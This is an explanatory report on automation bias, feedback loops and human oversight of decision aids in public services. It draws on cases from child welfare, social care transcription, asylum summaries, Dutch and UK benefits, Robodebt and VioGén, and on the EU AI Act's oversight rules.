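In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed the agency's workers and watched them at work. How much the workers relied on the score depended on what they knew about a family beyond the data and what they believed the tool could do. Those beliefs were partly guesswork, because the tool gave a score without the reasons for it. The workers also felt pressure from management over how they used the score. They thought the tool was mismatched with their work, because it predicted removal over the next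 two years and they had to judge whether a child was safe now.

In interviews, people describe their decisions after the event and can make them sound better than they were, whereas the Douglas County recordings captured the discussion itself. However, the Allegheny interviews are consistent with what staff there did during the scoring fault, when they were less likely to follow a score if it was wrong. Some workers may also have followed scores they didn't believe because of pressure from management.

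For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new tool that estimated a convicted person's risk of reoffending. Most of the judges ignored it, and some called it "useless" or a waste of time.

Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms does not explain the judges' disregard for the score, although it resembles algorithm aversion. Counties had different customs about the reports that judges receive before sentencing. The state's sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of opposition, and information about it was poorly communicated to judges. On this account, many judges never paid enough attention to the score to judge its accuracy. An agency would therefore be wrong to treat their disregard as a professional judgment of the tool, and retraining the model would not make judges read its output.

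### Language models that write the record

Caseworkers can see that a score comes from a tool and can reject it while keeping their own account of the case. When a language model drafts that account, its errors become part of the evidence under the worker's name.

In *Scribe and Prejudice* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied AI tools that record a conversation, transcribe it and turn it into an official document. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, described the study in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* The team held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland who had used a tool, and the rest with managers and technical experts. The study covered 17 local authorities. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, adds that 85 authorities were using the same product in 2025.

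Social workers used the tools in different ways, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care that summarised the study. Some let the software write the whole summary. Others recorded the meeting but wrote the report themselves, or dictated notes afterwards without recording anyone. Many preferred to use the software in meetings with other professionals, because some families and children had bad memories of police recordings.

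Most interviewees said they saved time. Some halved the hours they spent on documents, while others gained two or three minutes here and there. Several worked normal hours for the first time in years, and neurodivergent staff found the tools especially helpful. In the same webinar, Stephen Morgan, head of social work in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, said a pilot team had saved up to nine hours a week on average. He also said 300 of the 1,100 staff his council had trained used the tools regularly. After a full year, the council plans to repeat its study of how staff spend their time, which should be a better test than the pilot.

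Checking a draft took from two minutes to more than an hour. Some social workers compared the draft line by line with what they remembered and saved no time. Others looked for glaring mistakes and then pasted the text into the case system. Every authority held the social worker responsible for the final record, but there was no agreement on what a proper check involved.

Some of the errors were serious. One draft described symptoms of suicidal thinking that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and the social worker removed them before filing the record. Other drafts had the wrong names or focused on pets and the weather when the important matter was that a child's parents were fighting. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a long time correcting it.

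None of the interviewees thought that such errors had got into their own files, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' files. Some people must therefore be missing errors while confident that they catch them. The number cannot be determined from the study because councils mostly measured time saved and seldom measured the quality of the records.

Whether staff keep the time they save will affect how well they check the drafts. Morgan said that his council would not use the saved time to give social workers more cases, but that other areas had done so. Parker also reports a team leader's concern that targets could eventually absorb the benefit. If a council raises caseloads because drafting is faster, social workers will have less time for the checks that make the drafts safe. This would be damaging organisational feedback, though it would count as a success in an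 efficiency study.

### Asylum interviews in summary

The UK government tried a similar tool on asylum claims in 2024. It condensed each interview transcript that officials use to decide a claim into a short document. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on two eight-week pilots. In the first, 60 officials had the tool and 15 did not, and in the second, 45 had it and 15 did not. Across both pilots, officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

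Officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. They recorded these times themselves, and the figure excludes the work of the technical specialists who read every summary before officials saw it.

The specialists removed the 9 percent of summaries that they found inaccurate or incomplete. This protected asylum seekers during the pilots, but it also meant that the pilots could not show how officials would have handled those summaries, including how many they would have recognised as faulty. The Home Office found similar decision quality with and without the tool in a sample of decisions, but officials using the tool saw only summaries that the specialists had passed.

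Even after this filtering, a survey with only 26 usable responses found that 23 percent of respondents, or about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. Twenty of the 26 said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only eleven thought it gave the right amount of information.

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Officials who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for it, and some said they saved little time as a result. The department's other tool, which searched for policy information about asylum seekers' home countries, gave references. Officials had to open the full policy document before relying on what the tool found, but the tool still saved them an average of 37 minutes per case. References may therefore take up less time than the designers of the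 summary tool feared, although finding a policy and summarising an interview are different tasks.

None of the eleven officials interviewed about the summaries thought the summaries had influenced a decision. This is only weak evidence that they had no influence, because a summary affects which parts of a transcript an official reads closely, and the official may not notice what it left out. In Glickman and Sharot's dot experiments, people seemed to underestimate how much a biased algorithm had influenced them.

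Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that the tool ran on GPT-4, an older language model, so the 9 percent figure may be out of date. A newer model could make fewer or different errors. The government repeated the pilots' error figures in an answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, and said that the tool was not yet in operational use.

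### Errors that a quick read can miss

A social worker can catch an invented statement if she was in the room and remembers the conversation. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. Auditors in Ontario, Canada, found both kinds of error when they tested 20 note-taking tools on simulated medical consultations. According to TVN24's *Miało pomagać, jest zagrożeniem. AI wprowadza w błąd lekarzy*, nine of the tools added false information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 left out important details about the patient's mental health.

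These figures count tools that made an error, not notes that contained one, so they do not show how often a doctor would see a faulty note. According to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, officials replied that doctors must review the notes, and that they had received no reports of harm from the roughly 5,000 doctors using such tools. But a patient who gets the wrong treatment because of an error in an old note may never find out why.

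Patients catch some errors when they can see their records. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a case collected by Healthwatch England, which represents NHS patients. A scan had found "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis. The AI tool dropped the "null" and recorded that the patient had the condition. A hurried doctor could easily accept this because the sentence still reads normally.

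Other errors show up only when many documents are compared. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports that AI summaries of case notes used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" significantly more often for men than for women. Similar needs were more likely to be left out of a woman's summary or to sound less serious. A social worker could miss this even if she carefully checked each summary against her own notes, because each one might seem fair on its own.

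### How a false sentence could travel

Suppose the social worker in the Ada Lovelace study had missed the invented reference to suicidal thinking, and that it concerned a mother whose children the council was worried about. The table follows that reference through later work on the family. The family and later events are hypothetical, and the last column separates what researchers or patients have reported from what is only a reasonable inference.

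| Step | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafting | The tool writes that the mother has had suicidal thoughts | Observed. A social worker reported an invention of this kind |
| 2. Filing | The social worker skims the draft and files it | Partly observed. Staff saw apparent AI errors in colleagues' records, but the author of the invented suicidal thoughts caught them |
| 3. Reading | A new social worker reads the sentence as an established fact | Inferred from the way staff use earlier records |
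| 4. Repeating | A later summary of the file mentions "a history of suicidal thoughts" | Inferred. A tool that summarises a file would have the false sentence in its source |
| 5. Scoring | A worker rates the mother's mental health as a serious concern, and the rating raises a risk score | Inferred. Researchers have shown that workers' impressions enter some scores |
| 6. Deciding | The council takes a more drastic step than it otherwise would | Inferred. The Ada Lovelace study did not measure effects on decisions |

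The second step matters most for prevention, because the social worker who files the note may be the last reader who was present at the conversation. The next reader cannot check the sentence from memory, has no particular reason to doubt it, and may have little time to examine it. Douglas County's teams spent only about three minutes on a family's whole history.

At the fourth step, the error could start to look better supported than it is, because the new social worker finds suicidal thoughts mentioned in both an old note and a recent summary and may count them as two sources. The summary may also leave out the original note's date and author, which makes the claim harder to trace.

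The fifth step depends heavily on the type of aid. Douglas County's tool counts earlier reports and does not use notes, so a false sentence in them could affect its score only by changing a decision that the county then recorded. Other tools use workers' ratings. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examined about 2,000 child protection cases from Washington State, in which caseworkers had written notes and filled in a standard risk assessment. One of the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating was how well the parent cooperated with the agency, which is largely the caseworker's impression. A false sentence about a hostile parent could therefore be turned into a numerical rating that does not show its source.

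The same study shows that notes and ratings often disagree. Among cases where the notes described an unsafe home, 31.5 percent were rated as no risk on that item. For economic hardship, the figure was about 27 percent. Some mismatches have good explanations, such as when the danger had passed by the time the caseworker finished the notes. The mismatches also mean that a false sentence in the notes would not automatically affect the score. A caseworker who knows the family may rate what she has seen and ignore the note.

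A small error rate can still affect many families, because a file contains many notes. As a rough illustration, suppose that 9 percent of drafts contain a significant error, as in the asylum pilots, and that staff catch two thirds of these before filing. Three percent of filed notes would then be wrong. If errors occur independently, a family with ten notes would have about a 26 percent chance of at least one wrong note, or about 61 percent if staff caught none of the errors. These are not estimates for social work, where the error rate is unknown.

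Case files contained errors before language models existed, since a tired social worker may forget or misrecord what a mother said. Parker accepts that AI drafts could be as good as an overworked worker's own notes, or better. The fair comparison is between the two kinds of record after normal checking. AI drafting could still change which errors remain, because a worker who writes her own note is unlikely to invent suicidal thoughts but may well leave out a detail that a recording would have kept.

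The person a record describes could break the chain at almost any step if she sees the record. The asylum pilots lacked this safeguard. EIN, an immigration law information service, summarises a legal opinion that says the Home Office does not share the tools' output with asylum seekers. The lawyers also understood that applicants would not be told that officials were using AI on their claims.

An agency could test the inferred steps if it kept some recordings. Researchers could compare a sample of filed notes with what people said, mark the false sentences, and search for them in later summaries, ratings and court reports. They would also need to check what happened after someone corrected a note. Deleting the sentence about the mother from the first document would not remove it from a summary that already repeated it, or lower a score that a caseworker had raised because of it.

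## Inquiries and audits of failed or contested systems

Inquiries, auditors and courts can demand letters, software records and case files from several offices, so they can sometimes trace an error from the aid to the person it harmed, and back into the agency's data. They have examined systems that showed staff a recommendation, systems that showed staff nothing, and one system that used no AI.

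### What Dutch reviewers saw

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits agency, Toeslagen, used a risk model to choose which claims for rent and childcare benefit its staff should check by hand. The responsible minister explained the model to the lower house of parliament in a letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). Each month, before payments went out, the model gave new and changed claims a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2. Reviewers received as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time to check, so a family's chance of a check depended on staffing as well as on its claim.

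The reviewers did not know a claim's score or why they had received the claim. They compared the claim with the legal requirements and asked for documents if something looked wrong. Meanwhile, new claimants got no money, sometimes for several months, and people with existing claims did not get the increase they had asked for. The minister acknowledged that the agency wrongly cut benefits when documents did not arrive or when its own staff failed to record them properly.

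Hiding the model's score from reviewers prevents the simplest form of automation bias, deferring to the score. But reviewers still know that a claim is in the review queue. Staff reduced or stopped 60 to 70 percent of the claims that the model selected, and someone who finds problems that often may expect one in the next claim.

The agency later tested whether reviewers had treated these claimants more harshly than people selected in other ways. Its study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (Eerste Kamer, 2024), compared 1,200 claims the model selected with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign of harsher treatment. Two outside professors validated the design and results. Reviewers telephoned the claimant or a third party, such as a nursery, in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. The table gives the figures on documents for childcare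 benefit.

| Step in the review | Claims selected by the model | Claims selected for their large amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the sample | 600 | 600 |
| Reviewer asked for documents | 448 | 499 |
| Claimant sent no reply or an incomplete one | 221 | 197 |
| Reviewer then sent a reminder | 71 (32%) | 14 (7%) |

In the comparison, claimants selected by the model fared no worse than people in another strict check, but this does not show that either group was treated fairly. Most people who failed to reply received no reminder before the agency moved to reduce or stop their benefit. The comparison for rent benefit failed because reviewers had recently checked the same people and asked for documents in only 12 of 600 cases. The study did not assess whether the model was right to select a claim or whether the reviewer was right to cut it.

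### How past checks shaped later selection

Toeslagen built the first model mainly from claims that reviewers had already checked by hand and found correct or incorrect. It also trained later versions on claims the model had selected, which can produce runaway feedback. However, the agency added some randomly chosen claims, which gave it evidence about people the model would not have selected.

This feedback reduced one error. The model raised the score of anyone without Dutch nationality. Toeslagen had included this indicator partly because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because staff believed foreign claimants made more mistakes. The indicator lost weight as reviewers found more of these claims correct. The agency removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model in 2019.

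That correction took more than five years. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled that the earlier use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory because the agency had less intrusive options. A 2022 letter to the Tweede Kamer pointed to another indicator, based on age and the citizen service number, which immigrants usually receive later in life than people born in the country. According to the agency's study, this indicator also had a discriminatory effect.

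Random checks cannot correct training examples that reviewers have labelled wrongly. If a reviewer cut a benefit because a payslip was missing, the claim would presumably have entered the training data as incorrect. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 families each have 10 incorrect claims. Reviewers ask everyone for documents, and 5 of the 90 families with correct claims in the first group fail to reply in time, compared with 30 of the 90 in the second. The records then show 15 incorrect claims in the first group and 40 in the second. A model trained on these records would rate the second group as almost three times as risky, and checking more families at random would reproduce the difference.

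It is uncertain how much this distorted the Dutch model, but the distortion could have been large. In the childcare sample, about half of the requests for documents got no complete reply, although the agency did not design that sample to represent all selected claims.

Reviewers' own decisions could also reintroduce errors. After a check, a reviewer could mark a claimant for "different treatment", which meant a person would review future changes. In the agency's study, these marks were more common among people the model had selected than in the comparison groups. This was the largest difference between the groups, though the marks seldom led to another review.

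### What stopped the Dutch model

Toeslagen stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers to work on a growing backlog of objections and complaints. In July 2020 its managers abandoned the model for good because the agency had not properly documented the privacy risks, as data protection law required. Neither decision came from a reviewer noticing a pattern in the model's errors.

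Each reviewer saw single claims without scores, and so was badly placed to notice a pattern across claims. Managers could have looked at the whole list. They regularly evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield, but the minister conceded that they had not thought enough about its purpose or overall output. In late 2019, the agency finally described the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare claims to an advisory committee. A disproportionate number came from lone parents, people without Dutch nationality and families with incomes below €20,000. The minister said this was partly because the benefit pays most to people on low incomes, but could not rule out bias.

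Sources disagree about how much of the wider childcare benefits scandal the model caused. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes false fraud accusations against tens of thousands of parents and caregivers to the algorithmic system. The agency's figures suggest a smaller role. The model selected almost 93,000 claims from just over 80,000 people, and by January 2024 the government had recognised about 5,500 of those people as victims of the scandal. Even if there were only 20,000 victims, nearly three quarters would never have been selected by the model. The 5,500 figure may be too low, because the government was still assessing victims and because some people with valid claims may simply have waited months for their money.

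The law caused much of the harm, because under the agency's strict reading of it a small mistake could lead to a large repayment. A parliamentary inquiry in 2024 also found that the agency had built the model to find incorrect claims but treated high scores as signs of fraud. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023) examined the use of scores beyond the reviewers, which included several pilots. According to the agency's study, PwC found that sharing scores with partner organisations had not directly caused benefit cuts.

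Appeals gave little warning of problems because people filed only 3,700 objections, or about 4 for every 100 selected claims. Most claimants may have accepted the result, but people who had lost a document or did not understand the letter would have had trouble objecting.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to claim money back from hundreds of thousands of people. It compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax office records. If the figures disagreed and the recipient did not supply better evidence, the software could spread the annual income evenly over the period.

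Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her A$13,000 in earnings averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. The software would record A$500 of income in each fortnight for which she truthfully reported nothing, and calculate that the government had overpaid her. The annual total is correct, but she did not earn A$500 in any fortnight. Because the law based benefits on income in each fortnight, an average could not establish a debt.

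Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves and could ask employers for pay records. Robodebt removed most of that work and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In many cases, no official checked the calculation before the government demanded payment, so there was no reviewer whose automation bias could explain the error.

The scheme had no model to retrain, so one person's false debt did not make the next calculation worse. But the burden of proof hid the mistakes from managers, because a debt that someone could not disprove looked the same in the accounts as a genuine one. The money recovered also counted towards savings that the government had already promised in its budget. False debts therefore made the scheme look more successful, a form of organisational feedback.

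Some recipients won their cases at a tribunal from 2017. The government did not appeal these decisions to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public and harder to ignore, and it kept averaging income. In a federal court case in November 2019, it conceded that averaged income alone could not support a debt. It stopped relying on it and later repaid the money. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023. Amnesty International Australia's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* describes the debts as indiscriminate. This is accurate in one respect, because the method needed no profile of its victims and could misjudge anyone with uneven earnings.

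### VioGén and the meaning of a low override rate

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire in a national system called VioGén. The system returns a risk level, which guides how much protection she gets and how soon the police reassess her case. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers left the level unchanged in about 95 percent of cases.

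That figure alone can't show that officers defer to the software, though critics often cite it as evidence that they do. In an invented example, three police forces each assess 1,000 women, correctly raise the level for 50 of them, and leave the other 95 percent of levels unchanged.

| | Force A | Force B | Force C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels that the tool set too low | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, errors that officers would have caught on their own | 50 | 150 | 50 |
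| Errors that officers corrected | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors left because of automation bias | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| All errors left | 0 | 150 | 150 |

Force A has no problem. Force B's officers had good reason to raise another 100 levels but did not, so training or a different way of presenting the level might help. Force C has as many errors as Force B, but its officers would have missed them even without seeing the level, so they need better information or a better tool. To tell these forces apart, researchers would need some independent evidence of the danger and a record of officers' own judgements before they saw the level, as in Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment.

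The rule against lowering a level also reduces the number of recorded overrides. If officers thought 50 of 1,000 levels were too low and another 50 too high, only 50 changes would appear in the records. Officers also supply the answers from which the system calculates the level. An officer who fears for a woman's safety might choose the more serious answer when in doubt, and would then have no need to override the result. In that case, a low override rate would partly reflect the officer's influence on the tool.

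Errors in VioGén can persist because the police wait longer to reassess a case with a low risk level, so they have fewer chances to discover that the level was too low. But if protection prevents an attack on a woman with a high level, her level looks like a false alarm to anyone who considers only the outcome.

In January 2025 Spain's interior ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, which abolished the lowest level, "risk not appreciated", so every active case is now rated low risk or above. The change makes the tool's worst underestimates less dangerous without relying on officers to override it more often, but a woman in serious danger can still be rated low risk.

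### US immigration detention and a tool that changed to match its users

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment nationally around 2013. The tool rated how dangerous an arrested person was and how likely they were to abscond, and it could recommend detention or release. Officers and their supervisors could depart from the recommendation. The legal scholars Kate Evans and Robert Koulish, who studied the tool's records, found that ICE's changes to the scoring over the following years led the tool to recommend release less often. In 2017, ICE removed the release recommendations.

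Rewriting a tool to match officers' decisions can make its override rate meaningless. In a hypothetical example, a tool recommends releasing 30 of 100 people, and officers detain 20 of those 30 and otherwise follow the tool. They have overridden 20 percent of its recommendations. The agency then rewrites the tool to recommend release only for the 10 people whom officers released. The override rate falls to zero, although every person gets the same decision as before. An auditor who saw only the new figures might mistakenly suspect that officers were deferring to the tool.

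The change can also affect the remaining 10 people. An officer who wants to release someone may now have to justify it without the tool's support. This makes release riskier for the officer, as McLaughlin and Spiess's account of blame predicts. Hausman found that release rates halved, which fits this explanation, but the new administration also wanted more detention.

In *Velesaca v. Decker*, a case against ICE's New York office, the plaintiffs used the agency's data to show a steeper fall, from about 47 percent of low-risk people released before mid-2017 to about 3 percent afterwards. So large a fall looks more like the result of a policy that the office carried out partly through the tool than of officers' trust in software. Internal feedback had only brought the tool closer to that policy. The challenge to the policy itself came in court, where a federal judge in 2020 ordered the office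 to decide each case individually.

### The UK's test of a model for benefit reviews

In November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) disclosed that it was testing a machine-learning model on live claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the model helps select claims for Targeted Case Reviews. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check for overpayments, underpayments and fraud.

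A month earlier, a member of Parliament had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and with what results for different groups. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and stated that the department did not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the test if a review does not count as a fraud investigation, but the answer gave little indication that the test was coming.

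The department's main safeguard is that its staff will make every decision on a selected claim. Its most senior official, Sarah Healey, also said that the trial would follow existing safeguards and equality standards, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly. Some of the selection criteria will stay secret so that fraudsters can't exploit them.

Researchers at York Law School's Administrative Fairness Lab object that earlier Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and foreign nationals, and that only 21 percent of reviews find a payment error. Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP* reports that claimants have 14 days to produce evidence, sometimes including documents that are years old, and risk losing their benefit if they don't. The researchers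 want the department to explain its reasons better, ask for less evidence and review no one more than once a year.

Being selected for review harms the 79 in 100 people whose payments turn out to be right, even if a human makes the final decision. A good model could reduce this harm. If it raised the share of reviews that find an error from 21 to 35 percent, the department could find the same number of errors with 60 reviews instead of 100. To test this fairly, the department would have to count underpayments as errors and leave out people whose only fault was missing the deadline.

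### Lessons from DWP's earlier model

DWP already uses a model to flag requests for advances, which are early payments to new Universal Credit claimants. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's fairness assessment, describes two protections that the new test could copy. Staff who examine a flagged request see no score and do not know that a model referred it. Their queue also includes randomly chosen requests. Reviewers therefore have less reason than their Dutch counterparts to assume that every request is suspicious, and the department learns about requests the model would not have flagged.

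The department reports that the model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as random selection. That could mean that 15 percent of the requests it selects are fraudulent instead of 5 percent, or 60 percent instead of 20 percent, and the number of honest people delayed would differ greatly between the two cases. The median delay is short, at one day for requests that staff then approve.

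The same random group can't show whether staff judge requests correctly. The tool's public record, also titled DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that the tool learns from the outcomes of past requests. For the fairness assessment, the department counts a referral as correct if staff refuse the payment. Wrongful refusals could therefore both train the model and seem to confirm its referrals, as needless removals can at a child protection agency. Independently re-examining some refusals would expose this problem, but collecting more data of the same kind would not.

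The assessment for 2024–25 found that the model flagged people in some age groups more often than those aged 35 to 44, although staff were less likely to refuse them. It also flagged foreign nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff refused flagged people from both groups at about the same rate. The age result is stronger evidence of a fault, because it suggests that the model is more likely to send honest people from those groups for checking. The department decided to retrain the model while continuing to use it, and said it had minimal concerns about discrimination. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it had enough data on.

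These problems were unsurprising. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the national auditor had noted evidence of bias towards older claimants, and that the department ran weekly checks in response. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal analysis, released after a freedom of information request, that found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. MPs had complained in UK Parliament's *The Department for Work & Pensions Annual Report and Accounts 2022–23* that the department had published no assessment of how machine learning affected claimants. In this case, outside pressure probably contributed to the release of feedback that the department would otherwise have kept private.

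Opinions on the result differ. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias. IMA (2026), the body that monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, said it was assured that the model's safeguards are effective. However, it relied on discussions with DWP and the work of other organisations, so its conclusion does not rest on an independent test of the decisions. The model's training data and the number of requests it handles are withheld from the public record, which makes such a test difficult for anyone outside government.

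### Separating automation bias from bad rules

One way to separate automation bias from other causes is to ask what harm would have remained if the same staff, under the same rules, had checked every output with full attention. Automation bias did not cause that harm.

| System | What more careful checking could have prevented | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits model | Cuts that followed from lost or missing documents | Discriminatory selection, delays and large repayments for small mistakes |
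| Robodebt | Very little, because staff seldom checked a debt before the demand went out | An unlawful calculation that recipients had to disprove |
| VioGén | Low levels that officers had reason to doubt | Dangers that neither the officer nor the questionnaire picked up |
| US immigration detention | Detentions that officers approved without considering the person | Detentions that the agency's policy required |
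| UK benefit reviews | Wrong decisions at the end of a review | The burden on people whose payments were right |

VioGén is the case in which automation bias could plausibly account for a large share of the harm, but it is also the case with the weakest evidence for measuring that share. In the Dutch and Australian cases, the rules caused most of the harm, so training staff to question the software would have done almost nothing for people who received Robodebt demands. They needed a lawful calculation, and an appeal whose result applied to everyone in their position.

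Financial targets can cause harm even when judgement is unbiased. An organisation that counts every stopped payment as a saving, as Australia's did, has a reason not to look for payments it stopped by mistake. DWP has committed to saving £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt work by 2030–31, partly through more Targeted Case Reviews, though this does not show that reviewers face quotas.

### Failures that never reach an inquiry

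These cases can't show how often decision aids fail, because governments rarely investigate a system that seems to work. Suppose a country has 1,000 such systems and its inquiries have exposed five disasters. The inquiry reports would look the same whether those were the only failures or another 45 systems had harmed people who were too few, too poor or too scattered to attract attention.

Inquiries also tend to start after a visible harm, which distorts the view of a single tool. Suppose a tool gave a low risk level to 90 percent of all the women assessed, including half of those later killed by a partner. Women with higher levels would then be killed at nine times the rate of the others, so the tool would be separating the groups quite well while still missing half of the deaths. Someone who studied only the deaths might think the tool was no better than a coin toss, because calculating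 the difference in rates also requires the risk levels of the women who survived.

The same bias affects what inquiries can reveal about causes. A court can recognise the pattern left by a wrong calculation applied to hundreds of thousands of people. But when a caseworker gives a score slightly too much weight, the file looks ordinary, the decision is defensible, and the person concerned may never suspect that an aid was involved. Automation bias could therefore be common in daily work and still appear in few inquiry reports.

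## Laws that require human oversight

Legislators and courts have mostly responded to the risks of decision aids by requiring a person to supervise the aid or make the final decision. None of the laws described here sets a minimum time for reviewing a case or a share of errors that the reviewer must catch. The laws differ in whom they bind, what counts as human involvement, and what happens when no human is involved.

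### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. Its list of these systems includes tools that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits and services, and some tools for police, asylum officials and judges. AI in medical devices can count as high-risk under separate product rules. It is less clear whether child protection tools count, because the list does not mention investigations of families. The Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging.

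*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The maker must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, or "automation bias".

The AI Act requires makers to enable awareness of automation bias, but a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. Most participants in Vicente and Matute's tissue experiment noticed mistakes in the advice, yet many went on following it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on makers does not adequately address causes of the bias in an aid's design and the setting where people use it. A software company can explain the bias in a manual, for example, but it does not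 decide how many claims an officer must finish each week. Laux and Ruschemeier also ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and tell people when it is used to help make decisions about them. "Support" could include enough time to read a file, but the article does not mention time and lets organisations arrange their own resources.

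Organisations must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. User feedback produces changes in how officers use the aid, but an agency that deleted its logs after six months could not compare officers' use in their first month with their use a year later.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. Separate verification matters because adding a crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's flight simulator study.

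### Feedback loops and systems that keep learning

Article 15 is the Act's most direct response to data feedback. It requires makers to eliminate or reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". But this duty applies only to systems that "continue to learn" after release.

Many decision aids do not learn between versions. The model in Douglas County, for example, applied fixed weights to each family's records. Its score changed the team's decision on the lacerations, and that decision became an input to the family's next score. The model's output therefore influenced a later input, but a rule like Article 15 would not apply because the model itself stayed the same.

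It is less clear whether periodic retraining counts as learning. An agency that buys a new version every year, trained on its staff's latest decisions, could argue that each version is a finished product. A regulator could answer that the yearly cycle is a slow form of learning. Article 10, on training data, partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to examine their data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs. If scores had made investigators more likely to remove children, a developer who trained the next model on those removals would have to consider that influence.

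Neither article plainly covers user feedback. A caseworker's first judgement can drift towards the aid's errors, as participants' judgements did in Glickman and Sharot's experiments, even though the software and its training data do not change.

### High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028

As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 10, 14, 15 and 26 do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in the Act, including benefits tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that will check compliance.

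The rules apply to a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that launched a tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years without meeting the new duties. In that time, its staff could form lasting habits and its developers could retrain the model several times. It is debatable whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

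The same regulation weakened a training duty that had applied since February 2025. Organisations had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. In a change that could help researchers, organisations that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect bias. An agency could use such data to test for selective adherence, by checking whether officers follow high scores more often when the claimant belongs to a minority.

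### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

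Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human review at the end of the process. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

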